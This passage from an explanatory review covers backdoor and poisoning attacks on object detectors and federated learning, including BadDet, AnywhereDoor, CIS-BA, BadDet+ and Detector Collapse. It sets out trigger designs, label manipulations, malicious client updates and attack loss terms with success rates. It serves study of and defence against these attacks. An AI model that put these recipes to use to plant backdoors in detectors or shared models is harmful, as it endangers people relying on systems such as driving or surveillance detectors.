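# Backdoors and model poisoning in object detectors and federated learning

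## What are object detectors, federated learning, backdoors and model poisoning?

An object detector is a machine-learning model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class, such as car, pedestrian or bicycle. Self-driving cars and surveillance cameras depend on them. In federated learning, many devices or institutions, called clients, jointly train one model. The clients keep their data and send only model updates to a central server, which combines them.

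A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern or object. Poisoning means corrupting what goes into training, either the examples or, in federated learning, the changes that clients send. Attacks on detectors and on federated learning belong together because both corrupt a model during training and can aim to make it fail completely or in a way the attacker chooses.

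### From a street photograph to a list of boxes

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) described YOLO, a detector that passes the whole picture through a single network once. YOLO resizes the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The network predicts two boxes for each cell, so it outputs 98 candidate boxes whether the picture shows a crowded street or an empty one.

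Each candidate box has a confidence score. Training pushes that score towards zero if the cell holds no object, and otherwise towards the overlap between the box and the object's true position. For each cell, the detector also predicts a probability for every class, assuming the cell holds an object. It multiplies the box's confidence by the cell's class probability, so a box with confidence 0.8 in a cell with a "car" probability of 0.9 gets a car score of 0.72.

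Many detectors have a separate score, usually called objectness, for whether a region holds anything of interest. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) defined it as membership in any of the object classes as opposed to the background. An attacker who can lower objectness everywhere makes the detector treat a whole street as background, while raising it makes the detector treat even bare asphalt as a candidate object.

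Most candidates score low, and a confidence filter removes every box below a threshold. Suppose five boxes survive: three around the car (0.72, 0.65 and 0.40), one around the signpost, which the network has labelled a pedestrian (0.70), and one around the real pedestrian (0.60). Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best box remaining. Here it deletes two of the car boxes and leaves three boxes, including the signpost wrongly labelled a pedestrian. NMS compares boxes with one another, so its work grows with the number that pass the filter.

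Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If the pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

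### One stage, two stages, or a fixed set of slots

YOLO is a one-stage detector, which means the network outputs boxes and classes together. Ren and colleagues' Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A small network slides over roughly 2,400 positions in the image, with nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each, or about 21,600 in all. For each box, it predicts an objectness score and a first correction to the box's position. A second network takes the best proposals, typically 300, classifies each and corrects its box again. NMS then removes duplicates. *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016) points out that the running time depends on how many proposals the first stage passes on, because part of the computation runs once per proposal.

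DETR, the detector introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), does not need NMS. It has a fixed number of output slots, set well above the number of objects in a typical picture, and each slot outputs either a box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error, and every unpaired slot should output "no object". A second box on the same car therefore counts as a mistake, and the network learns not to produce one. The fixed number of slots also limits how many boxes DETR can produce for any image.

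Some YOLO versions have since dropped NMS too. *YOLO26* (2026), a review of the detector of that name, reports that YOLOv10 did so in 2024 and that YOLO26 also works without it. YOLOv13, released between them, still uses NMS, according to an earlier paper with the same main title, *YOLO26* (2025). The name YOLO alone therefore doesn't show whether a detector has an NMS step that an attacker could overload.

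### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually sum up a detector's quality in one number, mean average precision (mAP). A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object of that class reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Every other detection is a false positive, including a second box on an object already found. A real object that no box matches is a miss.

For each class, the evaluator ranks the detections by score and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the classes.

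In the street picture, the only car detection is correct, with an assumed IoU of 0.8, so average precision for cars is 1. The pedestrian list has the signpost first, with confidence 0.70, and the real pedestrian second, with 0.60. One of these two detections is right when the pedestrian is reached, so average precision for pedestrians is 0.5 and mAP is 0.75. With a stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, the pedestrian's box (IoU 0.6) no longer counts, so average precision for pedestrians falls to 0 and mAP to 0.5, the same as if the detector had missed the pedestrian altogether.

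Even many false detections lower mAP only if some of them score higher than true ones. If the real pedestrian had outscored the signpost, the signpost would not have lowered average precision, because recall would already have been complete. With fifty false pedestrians ranked above the real one, average precision for the class drops to 1/51, about 0.02.

An mAP figure means little without its IoU threshold. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the backdoors that blind or flood a detector, reports mAP at IoU 0.5, at 0.75, and averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Its unattacked Faster R-CNN scores 58.1, 40.4 and 37.4 per cent respectively on the same test pictures from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

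### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning with phones in mind, since their photographs and typed words are good training data but often too private to collect. In its method, federated averaging, the server sends the current global model to a random group of clients each round. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns the result. The server averages the results, weighting each client by its number of training examples, and starts the next round from the average.

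The smallest network in their experiments had 199,210 parameters. The arithmetic is easier to follow with three clients and a model that has only one parameter, currently set to 10.

| Client | Training examples | Parameter after local training | Update | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 | +2 | 1/4 |
| B | 100 | 11 | +1 | 1/4 |
| C | 200 | 9 | −1 | 1/2 |

The weighted average of the updates is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the new global parameter is 10.25. Averaging the three trained parameters directly gives the same number. In symbols, with g for the global model, wᵢ for client i's trained model, nᵢ for its number of examples and n for the total:

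new g = g + Σ (nᵢ/n)(wᵢ − g)

An update is the new model minus the old one, and the server adds it to the old model. Signs cause some confusion in this literature. When clients send gradients instead, the server subtracts them, because gradients point towards higher error. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines an update as new minus old but then subtracts it. Taken literally, this would push the model away from what the clients have learned, but the formulas make sense if the sign is reversed.

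Federated averaging relies on the networks starting from the same parameters, which is why the server sends everyone the same model at the beginning of each round. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of small networks, each trained on 600 handwritten digits. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone.

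Clients' data also differ, since one person's photographs do not represent everybody's. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Honest updates can then point in different directions, as A's and C's do in the table, which makes a dishonest update somewhat harder to spot. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) calls federated averaging the most used aggregation rule, meaning the server's method of combining updates, and warns that uneven data make poisoning more dangerous. The 2016 paper mentioned clients that send corrupted updates but treated them as beyond its scope.

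Suppose now that client A is malicious and wants the global parameter to land on 5. B and C together contribute −0.25, so A has to contribute −4.75. A's update has a weight of one quarter, so it sends −19. With plain averaging, this is enough for one client out of three to set the global parameter. However, A has to guess what B and C will send, and −19 stands out next to +1 and −1, so it is the kind of update that robust aggregation rules are designed to catch.

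### What the attacker controls

A backdoor is a behavior of the finished model, while data poisoning and model poisoning are ways an attacker can corrupt the model. Either kind of poisoning can create a backdoor, but neither always does.

The weakest attacker controls only some of the training examples. This attacker might poison a detector's training data by pasting a small chequered patch beside the pedestrians in a few hundred pictures and deleting those pedestrians' boxes from the labels. Someone unaware of the tampering then trains the detector, which learns to treat a pedestrian next to the patch as background. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call this a dirty-label attack because the labels are false. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay plausible and only the pictures change, which makes the tampering harder to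 spot.

An attacker who runs the whole training process has much more freedom. *Detector Collapse* assumes this kind of attacker. Zhang and colleagues leave every label correct but change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the network learns to detect well on ordinary pictures and badly on pictures with the trigger. This is a strong assumption, but anyone who pays a stranger to train a detector, or downloads a trained one from an untrusted site, gives a potential attacker this much control.

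In federated learning, the attacker controls some of the clients. The attacker can poison a client's data and then train normally, or skip the training and send arbitrary numbers as the update. Sending arbitrary numbers, such as the earlier update of −19, is called model poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also applies the term to suppliers tampering with a model before delivery, but in papers on federated learning it mostly means a corrupted client update.

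In their federated learning paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and they use 20 per cent in most experiments. Their attacker receives the global model each round, as every client does, and has the malicious clients' data, but doesn't know the aggregation rule or the other clients' updates. The attacker never controls the whole training process, and honest clients' updates keep counteracting the attack.

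### Two meanings of denial of service, and two kinds of control

Denial of service means making a system useless. In the federated learning literature, this means reducing the shared model's accuracy until it makes so many errors on all inputs that nobody can use it. Elsewhere, it means wasting computing time, so that answers come too late or pointless work takes up the hardware's capacity. NIST puts both under "availability breakdown" but separates poisoning that degrades a model from energy-latency attacks, which exhaust its resources.

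*Detector Collapse* uses the phrase in both senses, sometimes for the same attack, since a flood of false boxes can both ruin the detector's accuracy and give NMS more boxes to compare. Each harm can also occur without the other. A blinded detector that returns no boxes is useless, but it leaves NMS with almost nothing to compare. If a detector finds every pedestrian two seconds late, it has perfect mAP but is too slow to use in a moving car.

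Zhang and colleagues use "fine-grained control" to mean lowering a federated model's accuracy by a chosen amount, without choosing which inputs it gets wrong. They measure the damage by attack impact, which is the accuracy lost as a percentage of the accuracy without the attack. A model that falls from 80 to 72 per cent has lost 8 percentage points, for an attack impact of 10 per cent.

A targeted attack or a backdoor aims to cause errors on inputs the attacker chooses. A backdoored model may still score 80 per cent on an ordinary test and fail only when the trigger is present. Studies usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered cases in which the intended error occurs, but they disagree on what counts as a case. If a trigger is meant to hide both objects in the street picture but hides only the pedestrian, the rate is 50 per cent when counted by objects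 and zero when counted by images in which every object is hidden.

The two kinds of control also show up differently in testing. Ordinary tests can reveal a small loss of accuracy, but with no unpoisoned model for comparison at the server, the loss may look like a limit of the data. A good backdoor barely changes the ordinary test score, and a tester who does not know the trigger has little reason to include it in the test images.

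## What can a backdoor make an object detector do?

An image classifier gives each picture a single label, and a backdoor usually forces that label to a class the attacker has chosen. A detector returns a list of boxes, which gives the attacker more options. A backdoor can add a box, remove one or change the class of one. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on cleaning backdoored detectors, calls these three kinds of attack generation, disappearance and misclassification.

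Most of this vocabulary comes from *BadDet*, by Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022). They assume an attacker who publishes a poisoned training set but has no access to the training. They poisoned two collections of photographs, MS-COCO with 80 classes and the smaller PASCAL VOC with 20, and trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on them. The trigger was a small chessboard pattern blended into the picture at half strength, and they used "person" as the class for the attacks.

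### Four attacks and the false labels behind them

| Attack | Where the trigger goes | Change to the labels | Pictures poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 9 × 9 pixels, at a random place | Add a "person" box centred on the trigger | 10% | 95.4–98.3% |
| Regional misclassification | 29 × 29 pixels, on a corner of each object that is not a person | Change the object's class to "person", keep its box | 30% | 59.4–88.2% |
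| Global misclassification | One trigger of 49 × 49 pixels, in the top left corner of the picture | Change every object's class to "person", keep the boxes | 30% | 47.4–75.7% |
| Disappearance | 29 × 29 pixels, on a corner of each person | Delete the boxes of all people | 20% | 55.3–80.0% |

The success rates cover four combinations of detector and dataset for each attack.

Generation is the easiest attack to learn. Every poisoned picture has a chessboard with a "person" box around it, so the detector learns the chessboard as another appearance of a person. Its false "person" detections had an average confidence above 0.95, higher than many detections of real people.

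Making people disappear is harder, because the detector has to learn to miss them only when the chessboard is present. It learns this from poisoned pictures in which people with the chessboard have no labels, and clean pictures in which people keep theirs. Unpoisoned detectors lost fewer than 5 per cent of people when Chan and colleagues added the pattern, so it does not work by covering them up. The attack does need plenty of poisoned examples. With sheep in place of people and only 1 per cent of the pictures poisoned, the backdoor's success rate in Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC fell from 67.3 to 37.2 per cent.

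Both misclassification attacks leave the bounding boxes unchanged, so the detector still learns to locate the car but labels it a person. The regional version puts a trigger on each object it is meant to change. The global version is a scene-level attack, in which one trigger affects detections across the whole image. The global attack never beat the regional one on the same detector and dataset, probably because a detector classifies each region mostly from what is in or near it, so a distant trigger has less influence.

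The trigger's position during training also matters. When Chan and colleagues placed the global trigger at random in both training and testing, the success rate barely changed (58.9 per cent against 61.5). *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) instead trained DETR with the trigger always in the top left corner. A 50-pixel trigger then worked 87 per cent of the time in that corner. Triggers of 10 to 40 pixels, tested at 144 grid positions across the picture, worked only about 4 per cent of the time on average. A backdoor that works anywhere in the image therefore has to come from training with the trigger in many places.

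The disappearance results also show that a backdoor could make a detector miss most pedestrians while barely changing its mAP. On COCO, the trigger cut Faster R-CNN's average precision for people from 56.8 to 11.2, but mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

### Making any object disappear

Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack works on one class. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, designed a trigger to hide any object it is placed on. They put a white patch in the middle of randomly chosen objects of any class, covering 1 per cent of each object's box, and set the width and height of that box to zero in the labels. A box with no area has an IoU of zero with every candidate, so the detector gets almost no training signal that an object is there. The attack needs to poison only 5 per cent of the training data, and someone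 checking the labels might not notice anything suspicious, since annotators often miss an object in a crowded picture.

The attack was judged by mAP on COCO pictures in which every object carried the patch. The backdoor lowered mAP on these pictures from 35.2 to 10.6 for Faster R-CNN, from 35.7 to 7.7 for Sparse R-CNN, and from 39.2 to 13.5 for TOOD. On clean pictures, it lowered mAP by no more than one point. Treating these results as evidence of a strong attack assumes that a low mAP means the objects have disappeared, and later tests found that this was often wrong.

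### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

All the attacks described so far falsify labels. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) showed that clean-label attacks, which change only the images, can also make objects disappear or appear.

In one attack that makes objects disappear, the attacker scatters five patches of random noise over the background of each poisoned picture, without touching any labelled object. Because the patches appear only where there is no object, the detector learns to associate them with background. When the attacker later puts the patch on an object of any class, the detector treats that region as background too.

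Generation attacks use the same idea in reverse, making the detector report an object that isn't there. Cheng and colleagues put the patch in the centre of every hair dryer in the training set, altering only 0.16 per cent of the pictures. The hair dryers kept their correct labels, and the detector learned to connect the patch with that class. It then reported a hair dryer when the patch was on an empty wall.

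| Detector | Disappearance | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 50.7% | 94.2% |

For disappearance, Cheng and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the pictures for the two YOLO versions but all of them for Faster R-CNN and DETR, so the results in the lower half of that column are weaker than they look. With YOLOv3, poisoning 5 per cent of the pictures worked nearly as well as poisoning 10 per cent, but at 1 per cent the success rate fell to 43.9 per cent. They also tested only objects at least five times as wide and as tall as the patch. The patch therefore could not have merely hidden the object, but the tests left out small and distant objects, which matter a good deal on a road.

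The same model can have one trigger that makes it detect objects that aren't there and another that makes it miss objects that are. A noise patch used for the first attack succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time, and a copyright mark used for the second succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time.

### Choosing the failure at run time

In these papers, the attacker must decide before training what the backdoor will do. *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose while the detector is in use. The attacker can make the detector miss all objects or only one class, mislabel all objects or only one class, or report objects that aren't there. When mislabeling one class, the attacker also chooses the false label.

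An attacker can't train a separate trigger for every possible choice, because a detector can't learn so many unrelated patterns without losing either the backdoor or its normal accuracy. Lu and colleagues count 384 choices for a detector with 20 classes and 6,324 for one with 80, most of them pairs such as "person into car".

They avoid this problem by describing every choice with two lists of zeros and ones, each with one entry per class. The first list gives the classes to remove, and the second gives the classes to generate. To make people disappear, the attacker puts a 1 at "person" in the first list. To turn people into cars, the attacker also puts a 1 at "car" in the second list. Misclassification is therefore a removal combined with a generation. One small network converts the removal list into a pattern, another does the same for the generation list, and the trigger is the sum of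 the two patterns. For 20 classes, the detector has to learn 21 removal patterns, 21 generation patterns and how they combine.

The attacker trains these small networks together with the detector. At each step, the attacker applies a randomly chosen attack to half of the pictures in the batch. The small networks produce the trigger, and the attacker changes the labels to match the attack, for example by deleting the labels for every person. The usual detection loss then updates the detector and the trigger networks together, so the triggers become easier for the detector to recognise and the detector gets better at producing the output the attacker wants when they appear.

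Two further steps deal with problems particular to detectors. Many detectors process small regions of a picture, which could cut a large pattern into useless pieces. Lu and colleagues therefore make a pattern of only 30 × 30 pixels and tile it over the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 5 per cent of its range. They also choose the poisoned pictures carefully, because PASCAL VOC has 21 times as many people as buses. Common classes are the hardest to attack, since the detector is still trained on correctly labelled examples of them.

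| Dataset and detector | Remove all | Remove one class | Mislabel all | One class into another | Add objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 97.5% | 86.2% | 97.8% | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| VOC, DETR | 96.6% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 83.0% | 98.3% |
| VOC, YOLOv3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 97.1% | 54.1% | 98.9% | 58.0% | 98.1% |
| COCO, DETR | 94.9% | 55.5% | 98.6% | 59.6% | 99.3% |
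| COCO, YOLOv3 | 96.5% | 54.7% | 79.6% | 31.4% | 49.0% |

Making the detector miss every object works almost every time. The blinding attack in *Detector Collapse* has the same aim, which is denial of service in the sense of lost accuracy. Targeting a particular class is less reliable, especially on COCO, where turning one class into another succeeds at most 59.6 per cent of the time. On PASCAL VOC with Faster R-CNN, AnywhereDoor still reached 80.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 and 32.5 per cent for two multi-trigger attacks adapted from image classification.

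The columns measure different things. For added objects, a picture counts as a success if it has at least one more box than before. For turning one class into another, it is enough that a box of the new class appears over the object, even if the old box remains. Lu and colleagues write of hundreds of class combinations, but they tested class changes on only five classes (people, cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes), which gives 20 ordered pairs. They also acknowledge that attacks on one class sometimes disturb the others, particularly when the attacked class is common, such as "person".

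AnywhereDoor also needs a powerful attacker who controls the training and can later alter whole pictures before they reach the detector. Altering whole pictures is plausible for files sent to an online service or for a compromised video feed, but much harder when the attacker can only change the physical scene, such as a street.

### A trigger made of ordinary objects

At the other extreme, *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) adds no pattern to the images. Its trigger is a spatial relation between two ordinary objects, and the attacker changes only the labels. A hired annotator who cannot alter the images could therefore carry out the attack.

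The main example of a trigger is a person under an umbrella. The trigger is present when the umbrella's box extends past the person's on both the left and the right, and the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's. If the person's box runs from pixel 120 to pixel 180 across the picture and the umbrella's from 100 to 200, the horizontal condition is met. If the umbrella were 30 pixels further to the right, the condition would fail, because the umbrella's box would start at pixel 130 and leave the person's left edge uncovered.

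Zhao and colleagues searched COCO's 118,287 training pictures for such pairs and found them in 1,779, or 1.5 per cent. In these pictures they either relabelled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's box. The altered pictures have no patch to mark them, so the detector can fit them only by using the person and the umbrella together. Scores inside YOLOv3 give some support for this. In its 40 × 40 output grid, the "stop sign" score rose at the person under the umbrella but not at two other people in the same picture. The finer 80 × 80 grid did not show the effect, probably because its cells cover too little of the picture to include both objects.

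They tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on nine videos. In six, the umbrella stayed in a triggering position while the light, angle and distance changed, and the attack's average success rates were between 98.8 and 99.7 per cent. In the other three, people moved their umbrellas about, and the average rates were between 95.4 and 98.0 per cent. The backdoor can also affect the person and the umbrella at once. YOLOv3 labelled the person a stop sign and the umbrella a boat in 99.99 per cent of triggering frames, and in a separate test it failed to detect either of them in 95.4 per cent.

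The thousands of frames are weaker evidence than they seem, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the last three videos used only two people and two umbrellas. The backdoor also went off in some frames that did not meet its conditions. This happened in up to 3.9 per cent of such frames on average, and in 11 per cent in one video with YOLOv8. Zhao and colleagues traced most of that video's errors to positions close to the trigger's boundary.

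The method also depends on the dataset, because an attacker who can't add pictures needs a relation that is already common enough in it. In the reported tests, the backdoor became reliable only when at least 0.9 per cent of the training pictures showed the relation. A relation that common is also likely to appear when the detector is in use. Anybody who walks past with an umbrella could set off this backdoor, which makes it dangerous but rather hard for the attacker to control.

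### Did the objects really change or disappear?

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) re-examined the earlier attacks and concluded that the usual measures had overstated how well several of them worked.

A misclassification attack can produce duplicate detections. Suppose a triggered car gets a "person" box with confidence 0.8 and a "car" box with confidence 0.7. Both survive NMS because their classes differ. This counts as a success in the attack success rate because the detector has found a person, but the driving system still receives the car detection. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measure the true detection rate, which an attacker wants near zero. It is the share of triggered objects whose real class the detector still reports.

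They retrained BadDet's regional misclassification on COCO. With FCOS, a one-stage detector, the attack success rate was 99.45 per cent, but the detector still found the true class for 75.94 per cent of the objects. With Faster R-CNN and DINO, a later relative of DETR, the success rates were also above 99 per cent, and the detectors still found the true class for 44.74 and 58.34 per cent of the objects, respectively. AnywhereDoor's figures for turning one class into another have the same weakness, because its test also does not check whether the detector still finds the old class.

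Chan and colleagues had partly checked for this problem by also scoring the triggered pictures against the correct labels. On that measure, the mAP of Faster R-CNN on COCO fell from 36.1 to 5.3, which suggests that most of the true boxes had disappeared or had very low scores. They put a larger trigger on every eligible object in a poisoned picture, whereas Dunnett and colleagues poisoned one object per picture, and these differences may partly explain the duplicates. But the newer test is closer to the case of an attacker who wants the detector to label one particular car as a person.

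mAP is an unreliable measure of disappearance. When Dunnett and colleagues retrained Luo and colleagues' attack with FCOS, the mAP on triggered COCO pictures was 4.89, a near-total success by the original standard. Yet when they put the trigger on one object at a time and checked whether the detector still found it, only 28.65 per cent of the objects had disappeared. For Faster R-CNN, the mAP was 3.75 and the disappearance rate was 44.35 per cent. They found duplicate and phantom boxes beside the real objects, which lower mAP without hiding anything, and they suspect that the zero-size labels cause these boxes. Some of the gap could also arise because the mAP test puts a trigger on every object at once.

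The clean-label attack had a different weakness: it was less effective when the patch was scaled to the object. Cheng and colleagues had used a patch of the same size in training and testing, although a real patch looks smaller when the object carrying it is further away. In the retrained version, Faster R-CNN lost 61.81 per cent of objects with a fixed patch but only 38.23 per cent with a scaled one. Training with patches of random sizes raised the figure for scaled patches to 61.93 per cent.

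### Penalising the right answer

Dunnett and colleagues then built a stronger attack, BadDet+, which changes the training loss as well as the data. It penalises the detector for recognising an object that carries the trigger. For every predicted box that overlaps such an object by more than a set IoU, the attacker adds

−log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

to the loss. Here z is the box's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts a number into a value between 0 and 1. If the score is 3 above the threshold, the penalty is about 3.05. If it is 3 below, the penalty is about 0.05, so there is hardly anything left to gain by lowering the score further. Boxes on objects without a trigger get no penalty at all, which is why normal detection can survive. For detectors such as Faster R-CNN, where the classes compete for one probability, z becomes the true class's score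 relative to all the others.

The attacker adds these penalties together, multiplies the sum by a weight and adds the result to the ordinary detection loss. The penalty only trains the detector not to predict the true class. The poisoned labels determine what it predicts instead. If the triggered car is labeled as a person, the detector learns to predict "person", and if the car is left out of the labels, it learns to predict "background". The same formula therefore works for both misclassification and disappearance, since disappearance is misclassification with background as the target.

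Dunnett and colleagues took detectors already trained on COCO and trained them further on pictures, half of which were poisoned. The table gives the share of objects with the trigger, whatever their class, that disappeared from the detectors' output.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, boxes shrunk to zero | 28.65% | 44.36% | 97.89% |
| The same, boxes deleted | 35.13% | 39.65% | 97.43% |
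| Cheng and colleagues, patch of fixed size in training | 33.36% | 38.23% | 32.16% |
| The same, patches of random size in training | 55.24% | 61.94% | 79.92% |
| BadDet+ | 96.95% | 98.46% | 97.60% |

In the misclassification tests, BadDet+ had success rates between 97.27 and 99.45 per cent, about the same as the older attack. With BadDet+, though, the detector still reported the true class for at most 3.18 per cent of objects.

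The disappearance backdoor lowered mAP on clean images by about one point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN. DINO's mAP fell from 50.4 to 44.43, a loss that someone who could compare it with a clean copy would probably notice. Several of the older attacks damaged DINO even more.

### When poisoned data is enough

BadDet+ needs an attacker who controls the training, while the older attacks need only poisoned data, so the comparison is uneven. Dunnett and colleagues argue that this extra control is necessary. In further tests on traffic signs, they raised the share of poisoned data to the maximum. Luo and colleagues' attack hid more objects as the share rose, but never as many as BadDet+, and normal accuracy fell. With BadDet's misclassification attack, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced duplicate boxes of the true class even at the maximum.

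They offer a reason for each failure. A detector produces so many background boxes for every picture that a few hidden objects add very little to what it learns about background. With misclassification, FCOS and Faster R-CNN pair each object with several candidate boxes during training. The false label has to change the prediction for all of them, because a single unchanged box is enough to keep the true class in the output. DINO pairs each object with a single box, which should make the false label more effective. This explanation fits the traffic-sign results better than those on COCO, where the older attack left the true class in place more often with DINO than with Faster R-CNN.

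Poisoned data is fairly described as "unreliable", but it can make objects disappear without the attacker controlling the training. With DINO, shrinking the boxes to zero hid 97.89 per cent of the objects, slightly more than BadDet+ did. This result is in Dunnett and colleagues' own table, although they write at one point that disappearance attacks require control of the training. An attacker who can only publish a dataset may therefore hide nearly all the objects or hardly any, depending on which detector the victim trains.

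On YOLOv5, the older BadDet was better than BadDet+ at causing misclassification. In the traffic-sign tests with triggers in fixed positions, BadDet succeeded 96.57 per cent of the time and left the true class on 3.14 per cent of signs, against 91.97 and 7.54 per cent for BadDet+. YOLOv5's ordinary loss already penalises even a modest score for a class that the label rules out, so training on false labels achieves most of what the BadDet+ penalty was meant to add. Dunnett and colleagues suspect that adding the penalty pushes the scores to extremes and makes the detector fit its training pictures too closely.

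## How can one trigger blind a detector or flood it with false detections?

BadDet+ penalises a detector for recognising an object that carries the trigger. Two years earlier, *Detector Collapse* also changed the training loss, but so that a single patch anywhere in view makes the detector fail across the whole scene. Zhang and colleagues' SPONGE attack makes the detector cover the picture with false boxes, while their BLINDING attack makes it treat everything as background. Both deny service by reducing accuracy, and SPONGE also slows the detector down.

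Chan and colleagues' global misclassification attack also affected the whole scene, but it kept the boxes and changed only the class names, so a car that brakes for any obstacle might still brake. Detector Collapse is designed to make all of the detector's output unusable.

The attacker controls the training, pastes the patch into a tenth of the images and computes a different loss on those images. The labels stay correct, but this adds little stealth because the victim usually receives the finished detector and never sees the training data.

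### Two conditions

The ordinary detection loss L grows when a detector misses objects, invents them, misnames them or places their boxes badly. Write x for a clean picture and x′ for the same picture with the trigger. Zhang and colleagues require that

average L(x′) ≥ average L(x) + α

average L(x) ≤ β

The first condition makes the attack effective by requiring the trigger to raise the loss by at least α. The second keeps the attack hidden by requiring the loss on clean images to stay below β.

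Both conditions concern averages, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that the detector's performance collapses. Suppose the loss is 1 on each of 100 clean pictures, and the trigger raises it to 61 on ten of them and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises from 1 to 7, which satisfies the first condition with α = 6, although the detector still works on 90 of the 100 pictures. The conditions also don't distinguish between blinding the detector and flooding it with false detections.

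Finding such a detector directly would mean solving one problem inside another: among all the detectors that do as well as possible on clean pictures, find the one that does worst on triggered ones. Zhang and colleagues take a shortcut. They write a separate backdoor loss for each attack, designed so that lowering it produces the errors they want, and train the network to minimise

w₁ × (backdoor loss on triggered pictures) + w₂ × (ordinary loss on clean pictures)

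They rightly call this a heuristic, because the formula does not ensure that a lower backdoor loss raises the ordinary loss by α.

### Balancing the two goals

If w₁ is too large, the detector gets noticeably worse on clean pictures, and if it is too small, the detector never learns the backdoor. The right balance can shift during training, so Zhang and colleagues recalculate the weights as they go, using the existing multiple-gradient descent algorithm.

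A gradient has one number for each parameter, and training takes a small step against it. The algorithm computes a gradient for each of the two losses. It then chooses the weights that make the weighted sum of the two gradients as short as possible, where the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradient is (4, −2) for the backdoor loss and (0, 2) for the clean loss. Averaging them with equal weights gives (2, 0). A step against this average changes only the first parameter, which doesn't affect the clean loss, so only the backdoor improves. The shortest weighted average is (1, 1), with a quarter of the weight on the backdoor gradient and three quarters on the clean one. A small step against (1, 1) lowers both losses at the same rate.

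This stops working when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With one parameter and gradients of +3 and −1, the same weights of one quarter and three quarters give zero, and training stalls because no step reduces both losses. A backdoor can usually avoid this conflict because the two losses come from different pictures, which the network can distinguish by the patch.

### SPONGE: more boxes, with higher scores and smaller areas

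SPONGE's backdoor loss has three parts, one for each obstacle between a patch of asphalt and a false detection in the output.

The objectness part sums the probability that each region of the triggered picture holds an object, and training maximizes this sum. In a one-stage detector, this produces many extra low-confidence boxes. In Faster R-CNN, it acts on the region proposal network, so the second stage receives far more background to classify.

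The confidence filter removes low-confidence boxes, so the next part is meant to raise the class probabilities of selected candidate boxes. This affects mAP as well as the number of boxes that remain, because false boxes lower mAP only when some of them rank above real detections.

The last part makes boxes smaller. For a box of width w and height h in a picture of area S, the penalty is (wh/S)², averaged over the selected boxes. Halving a box's width and height cuts its penalty to one sixteenth. Smaller boxes overlap less, so NMS deletes fewer of them. For example, two boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, set 10 pixels apart sideways, have an IoU of 0.6, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 would delete one. If both shrink to 20 by 50 around the same centres, their IoU falls to 0.33 and both survive.

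Shrinking a box can also spoil the detection of a real object. If a pedestrian's box shrinks from 40 × 100 to 20 × 50, its IoU with the true box is 0.25. The evaluator then counts both a miss and a false positive, even though the detector put a box on the pedestrian and predicted the right class.

A flood of false boxes can do harm even if most are removed before the output. *Event Burst Trigger* (Baek, Lee and Lee, 2026) used false labels to train a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness, to produce heavily overlapping boxes. NMS deletes most of these, so the attack slows detection but leaves accuracy largely intact. SPONGE produces small, separate boxes designed to get past NMS and ruin accuracy too.

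### A sign error in the printed loss

The formula for SPONGE's class probabilities doesn't match its stated purpose. For a box with class probability c, the paper prints the term
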